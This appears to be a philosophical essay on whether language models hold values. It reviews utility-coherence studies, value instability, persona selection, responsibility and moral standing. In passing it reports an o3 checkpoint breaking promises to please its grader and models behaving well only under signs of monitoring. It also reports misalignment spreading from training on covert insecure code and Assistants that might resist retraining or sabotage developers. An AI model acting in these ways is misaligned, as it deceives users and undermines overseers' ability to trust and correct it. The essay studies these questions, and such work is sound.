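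Whether a system has a purpose of its own matters most on Varela and Thompson's view that things have significance only for a system that keeps itself going. Their view concerns what has value *for* a system, which is different from what the system values. Sugar has value for a bacterium that never deliberates, and a person can value a cause that ruins her health.

### Coherent preferences

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models make consistent trade-offs. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible states of the world, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and asked 23 models which of two they would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. They presented each pair in both orders and repeated the questions to estimate how often a model chose each option.

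They then looked for a utility function that would explain the answers. In their model, the utility of an outcome x varies from one occasion to the next around a mean μ(x), with variance σ²(x). The probability of choosing x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If x has a mean 1 higher than y and both variances are ½, the formula gives 84 per cent. The better such a function fits, the more coherent the preferences are.

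The fit improved as models got larger. In the largest models, fewer than 1 per cent of triples contained a preference cycle like the earlier one with tea, coffee and cocoa. Coin flips would produce a cycle in a quarter of all triples, because two of the eight possible patterns are cycles.

Few cycles mean that the answers follow some ordering, but the ordering need not have anything to do with value. A program that always chose the description that came first alphabetically would have no cycles. In another, more informative experiment, Mazeika and colleagues wrote 20 scenarios in which one situation led to another with some probability. Larger models rated the earlier situations more in line with their likely outcomes, which the alphabetical program could not do. This pattern disappeared when the researchers made the probabilities unrealistic.

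The models also answered open questions, such as which painting they would save from a fire in a particular museum. The largest models named the option with the highest estimated utility more than 60 per cent of the time. The preferences therefore carry over from forced choices to free answers, but both are only verbal answers, and the model never has to give anything up.

The best-known results are the "exchange rates" between human lives. The researchers fitted a curve to the utility of saving N lives in country X,

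U_X(N) = a_X ln N + b_X,

and looked for numbers of lives with equal utility. For GPT-4o, a model from OpenAI, they calculated that about ten American lives were worth one Japanese life. They also found that it put its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American, though the same model may deny such preferences when someone asks outright.

These rates may overstate the preferences behind them. If two countries have the same slope a, then one life in the favoured country is worth exp(Δb/a) lives in the other, where Δb is the gap between their b values. A gap of 0.2 gives a rate of 1.2 when a is 1, but 7.4 when a is 0.1. A model whose preferences depend only weakly on the number of lives can therefore have an extreme exchange rate and only a slight preference between countries.

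### Changing the question

In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) used GPT-4o to repeat the comparison of lives across 11 countries. When the model had to favour one country or the other, it again preferred some countries to others. When it could also answer "No preference", it did so in every comparison.

A person who has to choose between two identical coins may always take the one on the left without valuing it more. The forced choices may have measured a similar tie-breaker. But the neutral answers are not good evidence of equal concern either, since the model may have learned that "No preference" is the acceptable answer. A better test would avoid asking about nationality. For example, it could have the model divide a relief budget between disasters, and vary their locations from one version to the next.

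Khan and colleagues also gave five leading models 180 survey questions that people in 15 countries had answered. They reversed the order of the answer options, or asked for a number instead of words. These superficial changes often shifted a model's answers by more than the standard deviation between countries, which was 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1.

The instability extended to a simple decision. The researchers had a model rewrite job applications so that, for instance, one version sounded individualist and the other collectivist, and then asked the five models to rate the versions. Requiring the models to give reasons first significantly changed their preferences on three of six cultural dimensions, as did telling them that they were hiring managers, job applicants or career coaches.

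These experiments test stability directly, and the models did badly. The results are strong evidence against claims that a model has the values of a particular culture, but weaker evidence against claims about other values. A model may have no settled view about individualism in cover letters and still consistently refuse to help with a poisoning, and Khan and colleagues accept that preferences may be stable in narrower areas. The results also do not show that the low rate of cycles was an artefact. Mazeika and colleagues averaged over both orders, so a model that always chose the first option would have appeared indifferent between the options.

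### Values in ordinary conversations

Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025), in *Values in the Wild*, studied the values a model expresses in ordinary conversations rather than in response to a questionnaire. They sampled 700,000 conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude from one week in February 2025 and kept the 308,210 in which the answers required more than facts. Another Claude model then labeled the values it found in the assistant's answers. For example, if a user complained that a job didn't suit them and the assistant suggested reshaping the role, the label might be "personal agency".

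This produced 3,307 different values. Helpfulness appeared in 23.4 per cent of the conversations, professionalism in 22.9 per cent and transparency in 17.4 per cent. Many others depended on the subject. "Healthy boundaries" came up unusually often in advice about relationships, and "historical accuracy" in discussions of controversial events.

Huang and colleagues count any normative consideration that appears to influence an answer as a value. By this definition, "clarity" in a rewritten email is one of the assistant's values, even if the user asked for a clear email. Many of the labels therefore probably describe dispositions or instructed goals. Even transparency, the most stable value across tasks, had a standard deviation 1.23 times its mean. The assistant also often echoed the user, expressing the same value in 20.1 per cent of the supportive conversations where the user expressed one.

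The 3 per cent of conversations in which Claude strongly resisted the user are more revealing. In these, Claude shared a value with the user only 1.2 per cent of the time and was more likely to state its own values explicitly, such as harm prevention. Those values conflicted with the instructed goal, which is some evidence that they influenced its actions, and Claude also gave them as its reasons.

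The assistant could, however, have learned to refuse certain requests and add a suitable explanation that plays no part in the refusal. Human reviewers agreed with 98.8 per cent of the labels they checked, but this shows only that the labels fit the text. To find out whether the assistant treats harm prevention as a reason, a researcher could remove the harm and keep the rest of the request. If it does, the assistant should answer a question about a poison that exists only in a novel but refuse the same question about a real one.

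### Fairness, effort and incentives

Economists have a standard experiment for finding out whether someone will pay for a value. In the dictator game, one player divides a sum of money and the other has to accept the division. Suppose the sum is 10 dollars and the first player keeps x, which is at least 5. A common model of inequality aversion gives this player a utility of

x − β(2x − 10),

where β measures how much the player dislikes being ahead. Each extra dollar kept adds 1 − 2β, so a player with β above ½ divides the money equally and one with β below ½ keeps it all.

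*What Do LLMs Want?* (Cook, Modig and colleagues, 2025) found that most language models favour equal splits in games about dividing money, and estimated that they are more averse to inequality than people usually are in experiments. But the models moved towards maximising their own payoff when the researchers disguised the social context. This shift counts as instability if the disguised version still made clear that somebody else would lose. If it didn't, even a person who valued fairness might have kept more. The money was also imaginary, so the models lost nothing by sharing it.

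*Do LLMs Have Desires?* describes a more demanding experiment that uses a model's preferences as incentives for better work. This requires tasks where a model can do better by trying, so the researchers chose writing tasks, including persuasive essays and grant abstracts, on which a forceful instruction raised the quality. They then had the models choose between pairs of outcomes and found coherent preferences in every model, such as preferring more lives saved to fewer. If a model writes a better essay when it believes that a good essay will save lives, its preference affects its effort. But a model could also rank the outcomes consistently and write the same essay whatever was at stake, in which case its preferences would not be affecting its effort.

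Similar answers from different models are hard to interpret. In *Do LLMs Have Stable Preferences*, GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 chose between tasks in pairs drawn from a set of 12. The two models' ratings had the same signs but sometimes very different strengths. Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models have more similar utilities, and suspect that this comes from overlapping training text. Shared text can instil real values, as a shared upbringing can, but it can also teach models to give the same answers about values without holding them.

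### The network, the character and the agent

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) reports a result that makes it harder to say who has a preference. Claude Sonnet 4.5 received a message in which a user offers it two tasks and flips a coin to choose between them. If the coin lands heads, the model will calculate a probability for two dice. If it lands tails, the model will write a program for poisoning a city's water supply. The message stops just before the result of the flip. The model continued the user's message with "heads" 88 per cent of the time and "tails" 1 per cent.

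The model showed the same tendency across 50 versions of the message, half of them with heads and tails swapped. The base model it came from usually gave each result a probability of about 50 per cent. But the model was completing the *user's* message, so the preference affected words that were not the assistant's.

Marks and colleagues' persona selection model distinguishes a neural network from the characters it can simulate. In pretraining, the network learns to predict text by and about many different people and fictional characters, and so learns to model what each of them would say. Later training selects and refines one character, the Assistant, and people who talk to a chatbot are mostly talking to this character. The network need not share the Assistant's values, just as a novelist doesn't share the values of every murderer in her books. Marks and colleagues think that we can sensibly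 attribute beliefs, goals and values to the character, even if it is doubtful whether we can attribute them to the network.

The model explains some otherwise puzzling results. When researchers train a language model to put security flaws into code without telling the user, it may also start to say in unrelated conversations that it wants to harm people. These behaviors have little in common, but a person who would secretly write insecure code is more likely to want to harm people. Inoculation prompting prevents the wider change, because writing insecure code on request is not a sign of bad character. Other researchers found a pattern of activity in GPT-4o that also appears when the network reads quotations from morally dubious characters. They could increase GPT-4o's misconduct by strengthening this pattern, or reduce it by weakening the pattern.

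It is less clear whether the character accounts for everything the system does. In what Marks and colleagues call the operating system view, the network has no aims and only runs the character, as a computer runs a simulation. In the opposite view, the network is like a shoggoth, a monster from horror fiction, with alien aims of its own and the Assistant as its mask. Either view can explain the coin example, since the network itself may have acquired the preference, or the Assistant's traits may carry over into everything the network writes. Marks and colleagues do not think the evidence settles the matter, but they note that assistant models usually continue other kinds of text much as a base model would, which is evidence against the network having strong aims of its own.

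Between these extremes, training might produce a simple mechanism that decides which character appears. Marks and colleagues imagine a network that can play Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, or Bob, whose knowledge ends in 2020. Developers train it to answer questions well but to deny knowledge of the 2024 Olympics. It could learn to play Alice most of the time and switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. Bob tells the truth when he says he doesn't know, and Alice never lies, but the system still misleads the user. Every character could therefore value honesty even though the whole system does not.

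A deployed agent combines a trained network with a prompt, tools and often a memory. One company's prompt might tell a coding agent to report every failed test, while another's might tell an agent built on the same network to keep its reports positive. If the first agent is reliably candid and the second is not, the candour belongs to the whole system rather than to the network alone. It lasts only as long as the prompt does, so it may be closer to an instructed goal than to a value.

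The choice of which bearer of values to consider affects how we read the experiments. When Khan and colleagues asked a model to answer as a hiring manager and then as a job applicant, they may have heard from two characters instead of one character with unstable views. It is much less plausible that changing the order of the answers also brought out a different character. Huang and colleagues studied an assistant responding to particular users, so some of the values they found may depend on both the assistant and the user. For someone who relies on a system, the whole agent is usually the most useful bearer to consider, since a prompt or a change of character can override the Assistant's usual behavior.

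### A model that says it values honesty

The late o3 checkpoint broke its promise in 87 per cent of attempts when it believed its grader rewarded finishing, and in 9 per cent when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. Suppose that this checkpoint says, when asked, that it values honesty.

An instrumentalist attributes whatever values best predict behaviour. The hypothesis that the model values honesty above all predicts low rates of promise-breaking in both conditions, which is badly wrong when the grader rewards finishing. The hypothesis that it values the grader's approval predicts the difference between the conditions. An instrumentalist can also combine the two. Let the log-odds of breaking the promise be c + w when the grader rewards finishing and c − w when it rewards honesty. The two rates give log-odds of about 1.9 and −2.3, so w is about 2.1 and c is about −0.2. Here w is the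 effect of the grader's preference, and c covers everything else, including any value the model places on honesty and any wish to finish the job. With w set to zero, the model would break the promise about 45 per cent of the time. On this evidence, whatever commitment to honesty the model has barely outweighs its inclination to finish.

A realist would want to know what happens inside the model. *Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* describes one way to test for a belief, desire or intention, by checking whether a candidate internal state performs the functions that define the attitude. To count as valuing honesty, a state would have to push the model towards candour in many situations and combine with its beliefs about what would mislead people. If researchers found such a state, and weakening it made the model break more promises, the model would value honesty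 but often give approval more weight, like a person who values honesty but lies out of fear. If the state only helped the model tell honest acts from dishonest ones, it would be knowledge about honesty, which a swindler can also have, and not a value.

The two views could therefore agree about the figures but disagree about honesty. Knowing more about the model's reasons would reduce that disagreement. Ward formally defines the intention with which an agent acts in terms of its reasons for choosing, and uses this definition to infer language models' intentions from their behaviour. A useful experiment of this kind would be to tell the model that the grader will approve whatever it does. If the model broke its promise to gain approval, it should no longer have that reason to break it, but if it simply wanted to finish the program, it should break the promise as often as before.

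Someone who thinks that values require a purpose of the system's own would say that the checkpoint values neither honesty nor approval, because neither helps to keep it going. Scheffler's requirement leads to the same result if the model feels nothing, since it may then write an apology but won't feel guilty. Both views are compatible with the instrumentalist's predictions, because they concern whether anything is at stake for the model. The instrumentalist considers the model's statement about itself false because it is a poor guide to what the model will do, while on the other two views it would be false even if the model never broke a promise again.

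The claim that the model values approval has to pass the same tests. It passes the test of action on this task, but it has not yet passed the test of stability, because the grader's influence varied between sets of tasks.

### Prediction

To predict what a system will do from its values, we need those values to be stable and to influence its actions. It doesn't matter whether the system feels anything or where its purposes come from. Values are more useful for this than lists of past behaviour because they extend to new cases. Marks and colleagues give the example of an Assistant that prefers not to answer harmful questions. We can expect it also to prefer not to be retrained to answer them.

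The reliability of such predictions depends on the conditions in which someone tested the value. An observer who had seen the o3 checkpoint only when it believed its grader rewarded honesty might have called it honest, and would have been wrong most of the time once that belief changed. *From Personas to Intentions* similarly argues that a model that prioritises users' benefit will generalise differently from one that complies when it notices signs of monitoring, even if they behave alike in every test. A tester therefore has to vary whatever is likely to change after release, such as the grader, the prompt or the chance of being caught.

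### Responsibility

Popa argues in *Human Goals are Constitutive of Agency in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* that we can't assign responsibility for what an AI system does unless we include human goals in the analysis. In one of Popa's examples, a program monitors a user's mental health. After many conversations it concludes that the user is recovering and makes no recommendation, but the user falls ill again. The program learned from the conversations, and no programmer wrote the rule it followed. The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that such machines create a "responsibility gap", because nobody had enough control over what they did.

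Popa replies that the gap appears only if we look at the program's operations and ignore what it was for. Its designers wanted it to help people look after their mental health, and they decided how cautious it should be in uncertain cases. Medical staff may have judged it suitable for this patient, and institutions may have approved it. Popa also takes into account the other norms a machine should respect. A toy robot that entertains a child by running around the room serves its purpose, but if it knocks the child over, its makers have neglected safety.

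Popa accepts that AI systems have a minimal kind of agency and can set sub-goals, but argues that the goals they ultimately serve belong to the people who design and approve the systems. This view fits the monitoring program better than the o3 checkpoint, since nobody wanted a model that would break a promise to satisfy its grader. But Popa's conclusion about responsibility doesn't depend on whose goals the system serves. A dog's owner can be responsible for a bite without sharing the dog's goal. Developers are likewise responsible for the grader they chose, the tests they skipped and the decision to release a model, whatever goal it learned.

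We can therefore hold people responsible without settling whether the system has values. Holding the system itself responsible would require much more. A soldier who carries out other people's plans can still be to blame, so Popa seems too quick to conclude that the system's dependence on human goals rules out its responsibility. The condition about reasons is a more serious obstacle. We blame people partly because they can recognise that they acted on a bad reason and change what they act on. The o3 checkpoint could represent its promise and usually kept it when it believed that the grader wanted it to, but this is not evidence that it could judge the grader's approval to be a bad reason for lying.

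### Moral standing

A being has moral standing if it matters morally for its own sake. On the most common view, this depends on *sentience*, the capacity for pleasant and unpleasant experiences. A newborn baby has no stable values and can't reflect on its reasons, but it matters because it can suffer. The studies of models' preferences can't settle whether a model is sentient, since a coherent ranking of outcomes doesn't show that any of them would feel good or bad to the model.

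Some philosophers think that agency without feeling could be enough. Dung takes no side but identifies the kind of agency this would require. He describes agency along five dimensions: goal-directedness, autonomy, efficacy, planning and intentionality, which here means acting for reasons. Autonomy is the ability to act without prompting and to learn from experience, and efficacy is the ability to affect the world without help. A system can score high on some dimensions and low on others. A person with locked-in syndrome, who can communicate only with their eyes, has very little efficacy but may score as high as anyone on the other four.

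On Dung's account, a language model that only produces text has no efficacy. A present-day coding agent has a good deal of it, because it edits files and runs commands itself. It can also plan, and although a user has to start it, it may then take hundreds of steps without help. But it isn't obvious that any of these abilities matters morally. Dung argues that a system must have at least minimal goal-directedness to have interests based on agency, but that having goals doesn't make those interests matter morally. Planning adds interests in the future, which may be part of what makes death bad, but it remains open whether those interests matter morally either.

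The most promising dimension is acting for reasons. If a system can examine its own interests and endorse them, it arguably cares about them, and this might make them matter morally. Robert Long, Jeff Sebo and colleagues made a similar argument in 2024. They see a realistic possibility that some AI systems will soon be conscious or *robustly agentic*, which roughly means that they pursue goals through states like beliefs, desires and intentions, and perhaps can reflect on those states.

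A model can easily write that it has thought about honesty and endorses it. The imagined o3 checkpoint says something similar and then breaks its promise, so a written endorsement is weak evidence that a model holds a value unless it also affects what the model does later. An experimenter could ask a model to examine one of its preferences and decide whether to keep it, then test whether the decision affects its behaviour in unrelated tasks without a reminder. Even if it does, the result would bear on moral standing only if a being can have moral standing without sentience.

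Marks and colleagues give a practical reason for treating the Assistant well that doesn't depend on this dispute. The network models the Assistant on human characters, and a human character made to do menial work without consent might resent it. If the network models the Assistant as resentful too, the Assistant may sabotage its developer's work. They therefore recommend treating the Assistant as if it had moral standing, whether or not it does. They also warn against simply training it to deny that it has moral standing, because the network may then model the Assistant as believing otherwise and lying.
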